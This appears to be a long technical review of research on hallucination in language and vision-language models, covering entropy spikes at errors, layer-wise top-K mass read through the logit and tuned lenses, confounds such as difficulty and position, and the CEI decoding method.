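In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured the fall in entropy token by token. Four Qwen3 models wrote long factual answers, and the language model Claude checked each claim using web search. Chakrabarti lined up the answers at the first token of the first unsupported claim and fitted a curve to the entropy that followed. The half-life in the table is the number of tokens it takes for the initial rise in entropy to fall by half. Entropy is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

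| Model | Entropy just before the error | Entropy at the error | Half-life of entropy (tokens) | Half-life of risk (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.01 | 2.68 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.47 | 1.48 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.42 | 1.25 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 1.39 | 0.2 | 4.4 |

Entropy more than doubled at the error in every model, and most of the rise disappeared within one or two tokens. A monitor that needs several flat distributions in a row to raise an alarm would miss this pattern. The detectors in Itkin's study, for example, took 11 to 13 tokens to react.

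The last column concerns a quantity that the writing model cannot compute from its own distribution. Chakrabarti compared each model with a larger one, Qwen3-14B, by taking the difference between the log-probabilities that the two gave to each candidate token:

δ(x) = log p(x) − log q(x)

Here p is the distribution of the model writing the text, and q is the larger model's distribution. "Risk" is the standard deviation of δ over candidates drawn from p. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and high if the larger model assigns much lower probability to some of the likely candidates than to others. After an error, risk took three to five tokens to fall halfway back to its earlier level, so for a short time the writing model's distribution looked settled while still differing from the larger model's.

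The evidence for the rapid fall in entropy is firmer than the evidence that risk persists. In the fitted curves, risk eventually settled within 10% of its level before the error, so it stayed elevated for several tokens rather than for the rest of the answer. When Chakrabarti repeated the analysis with DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model from a different family, the half-life of risk was only 0.9 to 2.2 tokens. It still exceeded the half-life of entropy in all four models, but by a smaller margin.

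The entropy signal fades quickly, which matters because errors tend to come in groups. In Qwen3-8B's answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, 50% of the claims that followed an unsupported one were also unsupported, compared with 29% of those that followed a supported one. For the smallest model, the figures were 80% and 74%. Neighboring claims often concern the same obscure detail, so the first error may not have caused the second. The pattern is a problem for detection whatever its cause. Across the four models, Chakrabarti counted 10,900 unsupported claims that directly followed another and 2,858 that began such a run. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the follow-on errors, so the warning sign was weaker for most of these errors.

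An intervention offers some evidence that the disagreement contributes to later errors. At steps where the two models diverged strongly, Chakrabarti adjusted the writing model's probabilities to reduce the spread of δ without changing its average. The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models from three families. But the larger model determined which tokens lost probability, so the improvement may partly reflect its better knowledge. The method also requires running the larger model throughout, so it loses the main advantage of a score based on the writing model's own output.

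### When the same distribution leads to both outcomes

Even at the first token, where the signal is strongest, no measure of the distribution can separate a prompt's correct completions from its false ones, because they all start from the same distribution. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, complete each of 61 prompts 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated. For "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", 3 of the 20 were correct and 17 were false. One correct completion named Naypyidaw and described how the city was built from scratch. A false one named Yangon and added, accurately, that it is the largest city in Myanmar.

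All runs for a prompt begin with the same distribution because they share the same input. In 23 of the 25 prompts that Akarlar analyzed in detail, the distributions of the correct and false runs clearly differed as soon as the first token was added. Some difference is inevitable once two runs have different first tokens, so the more informative finding is that correct and false runs rarely shared an opening before diverging.

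Top-K mass, entropy and first-token confidence at the first step are therefore the same for a correct run and a false run of the same prompt, so they may help identify risky prompts but not which run has gone wrong. The probability of the token drawn does differ between runs, but it can be higher in the false run. For Myanmar, the false answer was far more common than the true one, so the correct answer probably had the lower probability.

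Top-K mass might not show that this prompt is risky. If the two city names split nearly all the probability in the same 17-to-3 ratio, the top-5 mass would be close to 1, although the entropy would be 0.61 bits.

For 9 of 22 prompts about invented things, including one about a "Treaty of Borgovia", no completion was correct and nearly all were false. A flat first next-token distribution on such a prompt would reflect a choice among fabrications rather than between a true answer and a false one.

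Akarlar also found that the model's internal state before the first token predicted how often a prompt would lead to hallucination, with a correlation of 0.776. But within single categories, the correlation was −0.05 for prompts about invented things, −0.20 for prompts with false premises and 0.45 for factual prompts, and none was statistically significant. The state mainly distinguished kinds of prompt, the same shortcut that Seo and colleagues identified in question-answering data.

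The repair experiments that Itkin cites come from the same study. Akarlar replaced the internal state at one layer and one step with the state from a run that had the opposite outcome. At the most effective layers, this made 87.5% of correct runs false but only 33.3% of false runs correct, with 24 trials for each figure. On these prompts, sampling again gave a correct answer only 10.4% of the time, so the model already favored the false answers. Akarlar does not report how often a correct run would go wrong without the replacement, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference the replacement caused. The results also come from a single model with 1.5 billion parameters.

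### Finding the answer in a longer response

Any monitor of ordinary text would have to handle answers that can begin anywhere. The short-answer experiments avoid this problem. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, examined 500 responses from Qwen3.5-9B to questions that it had to answer in a complete sentence. They aligned the responses at the answer step, where the model chooses its answer, and compared correct responses with hallucinated ones. Comparing the beginnings of false and true answers in this way is close to the comparison missing from the RAGTruth study.

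Average entropy peaked at the answer step in both groups. It was higher for hallucinated responses, but the values overlapped considerably and the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). This does not show that the groups are the same, and the p-value does not measure how well entropy would detect hallucinations. Yeom and colleagues report AUROC for a related score, the probability of the generated token. The AUROC stayed between 0.55 and 0.62 in the steps around the answer, with no peak at the answer itself.

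Hallucinated responses also had higher average entropy at all the other steps Yeom and colleagues compared, before and after the answer. Some of the difference may therefore come from harder questions, which could make the whole sentence less predictable, rather than from the model choosing a false answer.

These results are much weaker than the AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.90 that Gabriel and Wang found for short answers. The studies used different models, measures and labeling rules, so the format of the answer may not be the only reason. Another possible reason is that many of the errors came after the answer step. In the hallucinated responses, tokens that could begin the correct answer had an average total probability of 0.77 at that step. If the right answer is George Washington and the model writes "George Mason", the first token is correct, its distribution can be sharply concentrated, and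 the error appears only at the surname.

Entropy also located the answer poorly. The highest-entropy token in a response fell at the answer step in only 20% of cases and within one token of it in 32%. Flat distributions also occur at other choices. In one example from Yeom and colleagues, an early spike occurs where the model settles on the general subject, Britain, and a later one where it selects a person's name, Nicola. An online monitor also cannot identify the highest spike until the response is complete. Yeom and colleagues suggest that classifiers trained on internal states, or measures of the model's attention to the question, may locate the answer better than entropy does.

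## What does it mean for a model to commit late across its layers?

The results so far mostly concern the distribution at the model's output. Two words can have equally concentrated output distributions even if the leading candidates for one have been ahead since the middle of the network and those for the other only since the last few layers. Fazli and colleagues tested whether this difference separates true words from hallucinated ones in image captions.

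Fazli and colleagues started from work by Lanyun Zhu and colleagues, who found that language models' predictions for function words settle in the middle layers, while predictions for content words keep changing in later ones. Object names are content words, and each one in a caption is either true or false of the image. Fazli and colleagues therefore asked whether predictions for the false names settle later than those for the true ones. They studied InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, three open models from 2023 and 2024, each with about seven billion parameters and 32 layers in its language component.

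### Labeling the words

The images and labels came from AMBER, a benchmark for hallucination in models that describe images. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 1,004 images for it, and annotators listed every visible object in each, including background objects such as carpet and floor. They also listed absent objects that a model was likely to hallucinate.

The annotators labeled images rather than captions, so a rule labels the words in each caption. AMBER's program extracts the nouns and discards those that are not on its combined list of annotated objects, such as "distance" and "side". It counts a remaining noun as truthful if it is on the list for that image and as hallucinated if it is not. Suppose a caption for a photo of a cat on a brick path also mentions people and flies, which are not in the photo. "Cat" counts as truthful and "people" as hallucinated. If "flies" is not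 on the combined list, the program discards it, even though it is also false.

Fazli and colleagues describe the labels as human annotations of words, but do not specify whether their hallucinated group contained every noun missing from the image's list or only the objects that annotators had expected a model to hallucinate. The difference could be considerable, because in Wang and colleagues' tests the expected objects made up only about half of the hallucinated ones that InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 mentioned. A group limited to expected objects would contain errors that fit the scene well, such as a fork beside a plate, and would leave out stranger ones.

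### Reading every layer

After a model wrote a caption, Fazli and colleagues reran the model on the text before each labeled word. To study "sidewalk" in "a cat on a brick sidewalk", for example, they would give the model the image, the prompt and the caption through "brick". They recorded the internal state after every layer and used the logit lens to turn each state into a next-token distribution, pₗ for layer ℓ.

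The next step was to choose which tokens to follow. They took the K most likely tokens at the last layer, the final candidates, and added up the probability that each layer gives to those same tokens:

M(ℓ) = Σ pₗ(w), summed over the K final candidates w

This is the layer-wise top-K mass. At the last layer, L, it equals the ordinary top-K mass. At earlier layers it can be much smaller, because the set of tokens stays the same even if a layer ranks other tokens higher. These models have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so a layer with a uniform distribution would give 40 final candidates a total probability of about 0.001.

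Averaging over all the layers gives the mean top-K mass:

M̄ = [M(1) + M(2) + … + M(L)] / L

Here, a model commits late when probability gathers on the final candidates only in the last part of the network. In Fazli and colleagues' plots for InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, truthful words had a higher layer-wise mass than hallucinated ones in the middle and late layers, chiefly from about layer 20 to layer 30. Truthful words also had a higher mean top-K mass in histograms with K = 40. Fazli and colleagues report that truthful words gained mass earlier in LLaVA-NeXT too, but they show no data for that model. They call the difference between truthful and hallucinated words a "commitment-depth gap".

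### A four-layer example

The table gives the layer-wise mass for three words in an imaginary model with four layers.

| Word | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Late | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Flat output | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

The early and late words both have a top-K mass of 0.95 at the output, so the ordinary measure doesn't distinguish them. The late word has a lower mean across layers only because its candidates gained most of their probability at the last layer.

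The third word has the same mean as the late one, but its mass at every layer is 60% of the early word's. It therefore gathers probability on the same schedule as the early word but ends with a flatter distribution. A low mean can come from late commitment, uncertainty at the output, or both.

A little algebra separates the two causes. Let d be the average layer at which the mass arrives, with each layer weighted by the mass it adds. The early word gains 0.05, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.15 at its four layers, so d is 2.68. For the late word, d is 3.61. The mean is then exactly

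M̄ = M(L) × (L + 1 − d) / L

The first factor is the output mass, and the second depends only on timing. For the early word, the product is 0.95 × 0.58, or 0.55. The late word has the same output mass but a timing factor of 0.35. The flat word has an output mass of 0.57 and the same timing factor as the early word. Dividing the mean by the output mass would therefore isolate the timing, but Fazli and colleagues do not report this ratio.

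In a 32-layer model with an output mass close to 1, each layer of delay lowers the mean by about 0.03. But the same mean can correspond to different delays, depending on the output mass. In one of Fazli and colleagues' examples, the mean top-K mass was 0.11 at a step where the model was about to write "There", which would have led into a hallucinated sentence. According to the formula, the probability arrived at layer 29.5 on average if the output mass at that step was 1, but at layer 26 if it was 0.5.

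The gap between truthful and hallucinated words seems to come mostly from timing, for two reasons. First, with K = 40, the output mass is usually close to its maximum, as it already was for the top 20 tokens in Shapiro and colleagues' text models. Second, if the timing stays the same, a drop in output mass from 0.99 to 0.95 lowers the mean by only 4%. But object words in open-ended captions may be less predictable than ordinary text, because many different nouns can follow "a".

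Where the gap appears also matters. In the table, the gap between the early and late words is largest at layer 3 and vanishes at layer 4, whereas the gap between the early and flat words keeps growing up to the last layer. A gap concentrated around layers 20 to 30 of 32 looks more like the one between early and late words. The mass at layer 32 for each group would show which pattern applies, but Fazli and colleagues give no figures for it.

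### What early mass can hide

A large set of final candidates can contain both true and false words. *Revisit What You See* (2025) examined 190 steps at which a model captioning an image named an object that wasn't there. In 95.8% of them, the model's 500 most likely tokens included at least one object that was in the image. The share would probably be lower for the top 40 tokens, but some of those smaller sets are likely to contain both true and false words too.

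Layer-wise mass is a total, so it can hide a switch between candidates. Suppose an image shows a suitcase and the model writes "handbag", with both words among the final candidates. At layer 20, "suitcase" has a probability of 0.7 and "handbag" has 0.1. By the last layer, the values have swapped. The two words have a combined mass of 0.8 at both layers, so the measure would show early commitment even though the more probable word changed from the true one to the false one. Using K = 1 would reveal the switch, but it would also register a harmless late change from "bag" to "handbag".

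Low mass at an early layer is also hard to interpret. The layer may spread its probability over thousands of tokens or concentrate it on a few that become unlikely in later layers. The relevant information may also be present in a form that the logit lens can't decode. *TruthLens* (2026) trained simple classifiers on a captioning model's internal states and found that real and hallucinated object words became easier to separate mainly between 30% and 70% of the way through the network, or roughly layers 10 to 22 in a 32-layer model. A state may therefore carry information about whether an object is real before the final candidates have gained much probability.

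The shape of the curves may also depend on the final normalization step, which the printed formula omits. Internal states usually grow in size from layer to layer. Without normalization, the smaller states of early layers produce smaller logits and flatter distributions, much as a high temperature does. Some of the rise in mass could therefore reflect growing states rather than a changing prediction. This growth alone would create a gap between truthful and hallucinated words only if their states differed in size.

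### Other uses of "commitment"

Several papers use "commitment" for a position in the text rather than a depth in the network. Yeom and colleagues' "commitment step" is the step where the answer appears. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured when a model's preference between "yes" and "no" became stable as it wrote out its reasoning. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared. The preference predicted the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer was right.

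In diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and can fill in several at once, late commitment can be deliberate. In *Deferred Commitment Decoding for Diffusion Language Models*, Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026) left uncertain positions blank until the model had filled in more of the surrounding text, and accuracy rose by an average of 1.73%. This delay gives the model more text to use, whereas in Fazli and colleagues' analysis the text is fixed and only the layer changes.

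### How strong is the evidence?

Fazli and colleagues compared object names with object names, so the gap can't simply reflect a difference between nouns and function words. Snel and Oh's study of unsupported passages lacks this advantage because its sound tokens included punctuation and word endings.

Truthful and hallucinated words could still differ in other ways, such as their position in the caption. Captions tend to begin with the main subject, which is usually real, and Fazli and colleagues note that hallucinations often occur late in long captions. If mass gathers in later layers for all words near the end of a caption, position could produce some of the gap. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) studied position, the model's uncertainty and how often objects occur together as possible factors in hallucination. The layer analysis does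 not match the two groups of words on any of these factors.

Repetition could have a similar effect. A caption of a bathroom may mention the sink four times, and after the first mention the model can partly copy the word from its own text. If real objects are repeated more often than invented ones, the truthful group will contain more of these easy predictions. Words made of several tokens raise the same issue, because the later tokens are easy to predict from the first. Fazli and colleagues do not specify how they treated either case in this analysis. A fairer test would use only the first token of each object's first mention and compare words at similar positions.

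The gap also doesn't show that late commitment causes hallucination, although Fazli and colleagues describe their analysis as probing the dynamics "that drive hallucinations". A small or blurred object gives the model weak visual evidence, which could both make probability concentrate in later layers and make an error more likely. In that case, late commitment could still be a useful warning, but forcing the model to commit earlier would not necessarily make it more accurate.

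The labels cover only whether objects are present, so the result does not extend to errors in number, color, action or spatial relation. One hallucination that Fazli and colleagues illustrate is a caption that mentions two suitcases. If the image contains only one suitcase, the noun is still labeled truthful, although the number is wrong.

Fazli and colleagues report no AUROC, which is the most serious omission for a warning signal. They write that the distributions of mean top-K mass "differ markedly", but this could describe very different levels of performance. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a difference between their averages of half a standard deviation would give an AUROC of 0.64, one standard deviation would give 0.76, and two would give 0.92.

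They also do not compare the mean with simpler scores from the output alone, such as the output top-K mass, the entropy or the probability of the chosen word. If one of these separated truthful from hallucinated objects as well as the mean does, there would be little reason to read every layer. Any extra information would have to come from the timing factor, so the natural test is whether that factor still predicts hallucination among words with similar output distributions.

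The claim that the result holds for K from 20 to 80 also needs checking, because the preprint that Fazli and colleagues posted on January 9, 2026 shows no evidence for it. The appendix they cite compares object words with the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and does not vary K. *Inject to Heal* (Fazli, Wei and Zhu, 2026), a later version published in July in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, reports the same commitment-depth gap and links to the data and code. Other researchers could use these to repeat the comparison at different values of K and to calculate the missing AUROC.

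## Do other studies of model layers find the same delay?

Fazli and colleagues reported that truthful object words gain probability in earlier layers than hallucinated ones. Other layer studies support parts of this result, but none repeats the measurement. Some track the probability of the token the model writes, some track the top-ranked token at each layer, and a few track the total probability of a set of candidates.

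These measures can place commitment at different layers for the same word. In the earlier suitcase example, a candidate-set measure would place it by layer 20, while the other two would place it later, when "handbag" overtakes "suitcase".

### Known facts that a model gets wrong

The closest precedent in text-only models is *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, by Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024). They wrote more than 30,000 prompts that ask for the same facts in several wordings, and looked for facts that Llama2-7B-chat got right in one wording and wrong in another. For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but completed "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information". Since the model got the fact right in one wording, its failure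 in the other can't simply mean that it never learned the fact.

Jiang and colleagues tracked the probability of each answer's first token through the model's 32 layers, and two ways of reading the layers gave opposite orders. With the logit lens, correct answers became visible well before the end, while wrong ones appeared only in the last two layers, which looks like delayed commitment. With the tuned lens, which applies a trained correction to each layer's state before the output matrix is applied, wrong answers were already evident before layer 20, while correct answers emerged around layer 20 in a steep jump that wrong answers lacked.

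In Jiang and colleagues' explanation of the difference, a model that recalls a fact successfully extracts it in the middle layers and soon converts it into a form readable through the output matrix. When recall fails, the model carries forward an early guess and converts it only at the end. On this account the wrong answer is present well before it becomes readable, so the study fits "later commitment" only if commitment means readability through the logit lens.

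The gap also shrinks when measured by rank instead of probability. At the layers before the output where each kind of token ranked first most often, correct answers ranked first in 78% of cases and hallucinated ones in 68%, on average across types of fact. Both were among the top five in about 93% of cases. When the model answered wrongly, the right answer ranked first in only 31% of cases, so usually the model had not retrieved the fact. In some examples, though, the right answer gained probability in the middle layers and then lost it.

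This study counts uncertain and irrelevant replies as hallucinations. In a manual check of about 200 errors, these made up just under half, and the rest named a wrong entity. Some of the early signal may come from replies that begin with a very common word such as "not", which a lens could easily detect in early layers whatever the question was.

Still, a simple classifier trained on the curves identified wrong answers with an accuracy of 84% using the logit lens, 85% using the tuned lens and 88% using both. For three other models, the accuracy with both lenses was 82% to 88%. But these results may depend little on timing, because Jiang and colleagues did not test a classifier that used only the output probability. They also split the curves at random, so one wording of a fact could be in the training data and another in the test data.

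### Late changes in image descriptions

*Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the probabilities of individual tokens in LLaVA-1.5. The images came from MSCOCO and from AMBER, which a different team created, so the study overlaps with that of Fazli and colleagues in model and data. Token probabilities were near zero in the early layers and rose sharply around layer 20. The probabilities of punctuation and words copied from the prompt, such as "image", then stayed stable, while those of many other words changed abruptly again closer to the output.

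In the hallucinated examples, the false word took the lead at this second change, with "dog" overtaking "sheep" and "red" overtaking "black". But correct words such as "boy" and "standing" also changed abruptly in the late layers, which is a problem for using the change as a warning sign. Wang and colleagues illustrate the pattern with selected images and don't report how often it occurs in correct and false words, so readers can't calculate an AUROC.

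Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs*, looked at which token ranked first at each layer. For an image of a black apple, "black" ranked first from about layer 17 until the last two layers, where "red" replaced it. The top token also changed in the last two layers for correct outputs, for example from "side" to "brick".

They then applied the logit lens separately to the attention and MLP outputs of each layer. "Red" never ranked first in either, but it stayed among the runners-up. A token like this can still end up with the highest logit because the contributions are added together. Suppose, ignoring normalization, that an attention part adds 3 to the logit of "black", 2 to "red" and nothing to "green", while an MLP part adds nothing to "black", 2 to "red" and 3 to "green". "Red" comes second both times, but its total of 4 is higher than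 the others' totals of 3. Lyu and colleagues propose that many hallucinated words build up like this over several layers until they overtake the correct word.

Both studies therefore describe one word overtaking another as the most probable, which layer-wise top-K mass can miss when both words are among the final candidates. The lower mass that Fazli and colleagues measured for hallucinated words must come from probability that sits outside the final candidates in the middle layers. These examples make it more plausible that late layers matter for hallucination, but they don't confirm the difference in mass that Fazli and colleagues found.

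### Do difficult words settle late whether or not they are true?

Rare or hard-to-predict words may take more layers to settle than easy ones. If hallucinated words tend to be harder, they would settle later on average even if being false had no effect on timing.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which the model's final choice of token ranked first. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" ranked first by around layer 5, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. Part of the reason is that early layers favor common words. The ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of Pythia's top predictions at the first layer, but only 33% at the last.

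Fazli and colleagues compared nouns with nouns, which removes this difference but not differences among nouns or among the tokens within a name. When Pythia correctly recalled a fact with a three-token answer, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Given that 15-layer gap between first and third tokens, a group with ten percentage points more third tokens and ten fewer first tokens would settle 1.5 layers earlier on average.

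Gupta and colleagues also examined incorrect recall, using Gemini 2.5 to mark where each wrong answer ended. In correct answers, the first token of a longer name needed more layers than a one-token answer. Wrong answers did not show this extra depth. They tentatively suggest that a wrong first token takes less effort to produce. This result is closer to what Jiang and colleagues saw with the tuned lens than to a general delay for false answers.

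Late settling is also common. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) defined a token's settling layer as the earliest layer from which the top-ranked token stays the same through the final layer. In five of six open models, more than half of all tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers, with shares ranging from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B across the six. Hu did not label the generated text as true or false. Llama's low share may partly reflect repetition, since the model fell into a loop in one run and produced only 45 distinct tokens out of 2,048. Hu also found that entropy fell in the middle layers, before the top token became fixed, so a model can narrow its options well before its top choice stops changing.

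In reasoning tasks, late settling can be a good sign. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) measures the share of tokens in a response whose predictions keep changing until deep layers. Across four mathematics and science benchmarks, this share correlated strongly with accuracy. The result concerns whole responses rather than single words, but it means that late settling can't simply be treated as a sign of error.

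A more direct test varies the difficulty while keeping the kind of answer the same. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short stories about families and had them complete a final sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The answer was always one of 14 relationship words, and difficulty depended on how many family links the model had to combine, from two to ten. They used the logit lens to track the top-ranked token and the total probability of the 14 words. This total resembles layer-wise top-K mass, except that the researchers chose the set of words in advance.

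In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both measures began to rise several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Curth and colleagues call the evidence from ordinary pretrained models limited. That evidence does show that a candidate set can gather probability later because the task is harder, even when the type of word is the same. However, the models made more mistakes on harder stories, so the averages don't fully separate difficulty from error.

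On multiple-choice questions, harder datasets did not consistently delay the model's choice. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) ranked the option letters at each layer and found the layer where the model's eventual choice rose most sharply in rank, averaged over 100 questions per dataset. In Qwen3-4B this was layer 25 of 36 on all four datasets, although final accuracy ranged from 86% on everyday questions to 41% on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level set. The layer also stayed the same across datasets in Mistral-7B. It shifted from 18 to 23 on SuperGPQA in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 32 to 33 in a small Granite model.

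Few individual questions can have had delays hidden by Qwen's average figures. On SuperGPQA, the option that Qwen eventually chose had an average rank of 1.05 at layer 25, so a different option was in the lead on at most five of the 100 questions. Since Qwen got 59 wrong, at least 54 of the wrong answers were already in first place. One layer earlier, the average rank was 2.22, not far from the 2.5 that random ordering would give, so few answers, right or wrong, can have settled much sooner. For this model and task, right and wrong answers seem to settle at about the same depth. Choosing a letter is a narrow task, though, and layer 25 may be where the model translates its answer into a letter.

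| Study | Lens | What it follows through the layers | Comparison of true and false output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fazli and colleagues | Logit | Total probability of the final candidates | Groups of object words |
| Jiang and colleagues | Logit and tuned | Probability of one answer token | Same facts in different wordings |
| Wang and colleagues | Logit | Probability of individual tokens | Selected examples |
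| Lyu and colleagues | Logit | Top-ranked token | Selected examples |
| Gupta and colleagues | Tuned | Rank of the chosen token | Secondary analysis of recalled facts |
| Hu | Logit | Top-ranked token, entropy | None |
| Curth and colleagues | Logit | Top-ranked token, total probability of 14 words | None separate from difficulty |
| Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | Logit | Ranking of option letters | None reported |

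To test the difficulty explanation fairly, researchers could compare the same noun, such as "fork", in captions of images that contain the object and captions of images that don't. This would match how common the word is and how many tokens it has, but the controls for position, repetition and output probability described earlier would still be needed. Difficulty is harder to match because a real fork gives the model visual evidence that an absent one can't. Small, blurred or partly hidden forks would therefore be the best comparison. If the model names those correctly but settles on the word as late as it does for forks that aren't there, difficulty is the better explanation.

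### When the lens misreads a layer

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores information in the format that the output matrix uses. Training doesn't require this, because later layers can convert the format. Suppose that the output matrix takes the logit of "cat" from the first number in a state and the logit of "dog" from the second. A middle layer could store strong evidence for "cat" in the third number, and a later layer could copy it to the first. Until then, the lens could give "cat" and "dog" equal logits despite this evidence, so an apparent delay in the decision would come from the late conversion.

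Gupta and colleagues found that this can badly distort early layers. Most of the leading predictions there were tokens outside the 1,000 most common when read through the logit lens, but they were mostly very common words when read through the tuned lens. The logit lens also gave common words far less probability in early layers than they receive at the output, and the discrepancy shrank with depth. The gap that Fazli and colleagues found lies mainly in layers 20 to 30 of 32, where the logit lens should be more reliable. But in the 32-layer model that Jiang and colleagues studied, the two lenses still disagreed about wrong answers at that depth.

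*TruthLens* reports that the hidden states of real and hallucinated object words are clearly separable even at the last layer, but that multiplying them by the output matrix does not expose the difference well. Any measure based on token probabilities, including top-K mass, would therefore miss much of this difference.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a partial remedy. It learns a matrix Aₗ and a vector bₗ for each layer and applies them before the output matrix:

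qₗ = softmax(W(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

Training adjusts Aₗ and bₗ to bring qₗ as close as possible to the model's final distribution, averaged over many texts. In the cat example, training could set Aₗ to move the third number into the first position, and the lens would then show "cat" at the middle layer. Training uses no information about which outputs are true.

The tuned lens's correction can also make an answer appear too early. The lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it can learn shortcuts from early cues to likely answers. If a model often gives the same default guess for a certain kind of question, the lens may assign that guess a high probability before the model has computed it. Barez and colleagues warn that the learned mapping can obscure intermediate steps, and cite evidence that it skips them more than the logit lens does. This could explain why wrong answers appeared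 so early in the tuned-lens results of Jiang and colleagues.

Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens because they wanted to know how close each state was to a readable answer, not what later layers would turn it into. The tuned lens is better suited to predicting what later layers will produce. A hallucinated word can therefore be predictable from early layers even if it only becomes readable in late ones. Repeating the AMBER analysis with both lenses would show whether the gap between true and false objects depends on the choice of lens.

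### Which experiments would show cause?

Both lenses provide correlational evidence. They show what an observer can decode from a state, but later layers may not use that information. To test for cause, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes.

When Wang and colleagues skipped only the layers where late changes occurred, some hallucinations disappeared. In one caption, "toothbrush" became "food". When they skipped the stable layers before the late changes, the hallucinations remained, and when they skipped both sets, the captions got worse. This suggests that the late layers contribute to some errors, but the results are selected examples, and skipping a layer removes everything it does.

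Activation patching, which Akarlar used to swap states between correct and false runs, is more precise. Gupta and colleagues took states from Pythia while it judged whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted them while it answered a multiple-choice question. When they replaced states in early layers, the model still chose A, B, C or D, but when they replaced states in later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of four models, the depth of this switch closely matched the tuned lens's estimate, which is good evidence that the lens can track something the model uses. The experiment tested only the form of the answer, not whether it was true.

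*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses patching in five models to assign layers to a grounding pathway or a hallucination pathway, then checks these labels with the logit lens. If the labels are right, grounding layers should push the prediction towards the correct answer on correct samples and away from it on hallucinated ones, while hallucination layers should do the opposite. This design could identify layers that cause errors, but it would not show that committing late causes them.

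To test whether earlier commitment itself reduces hallucination, an experiment would have to change the timing of commitment without giving the model new evidence about the image. A decoder that adds image information whenever the mean top-K mass is low changes both. A cleaner intervention would add a vector to a middle-layer state to raise the logits of all 40 final candidates, true or false, by the same amount. Layer-wise mass would then rise earlier without favoring any candidate at that layer. If hallucinations became rarer than after a random change of the same size, earlier commitment itself would be helping. Researchers could also lower the same logits before truthful words and check whether errors increase. Later layers might not treat the 40 candidates equally, so researchers would need to repeat both tests at several depths.

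## How can a decoder act on the signal while it writes?

A decoder that acts on uncertainty needs a trigger, which flags risky steps, and a response, which changes how the decoder handles them. If the response reduces hallucinations wherever the decoder applies it, the decoder will do well even with a trigger that flags steps at random. The most informative experiments therefore keep the response the same and remove or replace the trigger.

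Fazli and colleagues used the gap they found between truthful and hallucinated words to build a decoder called dynamic Context Embedding Injection (CEI). When the mean top-K mass (the probability on the final candidates, averaged over all layers) is low, the decoder mixes a saved state into the current one. The model computed this saved state from the image and prompt alone.

### How CEI produces a token

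The saved state is the last layer's output at the last token of the prompt. The model computes its first output token from this state, after processing the whole image and question but before writing anything. Fazli and colleagues call this state the context embedding. To check whether it is closer to true content, they compared it with the vectors that represent object words in InstructBLIP's output matrix. Truthful words were on average more similar to the embedding than hallucinated ones, and the difference was statistically significant.

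Dynamic CEI works as follows:

1. Before writing begins, the decoder runs the model on the image and prompt and saves the context embedding, c.
2. At each step, it runs the model on the text so far and computes the mean top-K mass.
3. It converts the mass into a weight, α, which is larger when the mass is lower.
4. It runs the model again on the same text, but at layer 10 it replaces the state h at the last position with (1 − α)h + αc.
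5. The remaining layers process the blended state, and the decoder chooses the next token from the resulting distribution.

A simpler version, static CEI, omits steps 2 and 3 and uses the same weight throughout.

The weight doesn't show exactly how much the saved state contributes, because that also depends on the size of the two vectors. The saved state comes from the last layer, and internal states usually grow with depth. If the saved state c were three times as long as h, a weight of 0.4 would make c's contribution twice as large as h's (1.2 versus 0.6 times the length of h).

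The formula for the weight is

α = max(α_max × cos(π/2 × M̄/β), 0)

where M̄ is the mean top-K mass, α_max is the largest possible weight and β is the mass at which injection stops. For InstructBLIP, α_max is 0.40 and β is 0.70. A mass of 0.11 then gives a weight of about 0.39, a mass of 0.35 gives 0.28, and a mass of 0.70 or more gives 0.

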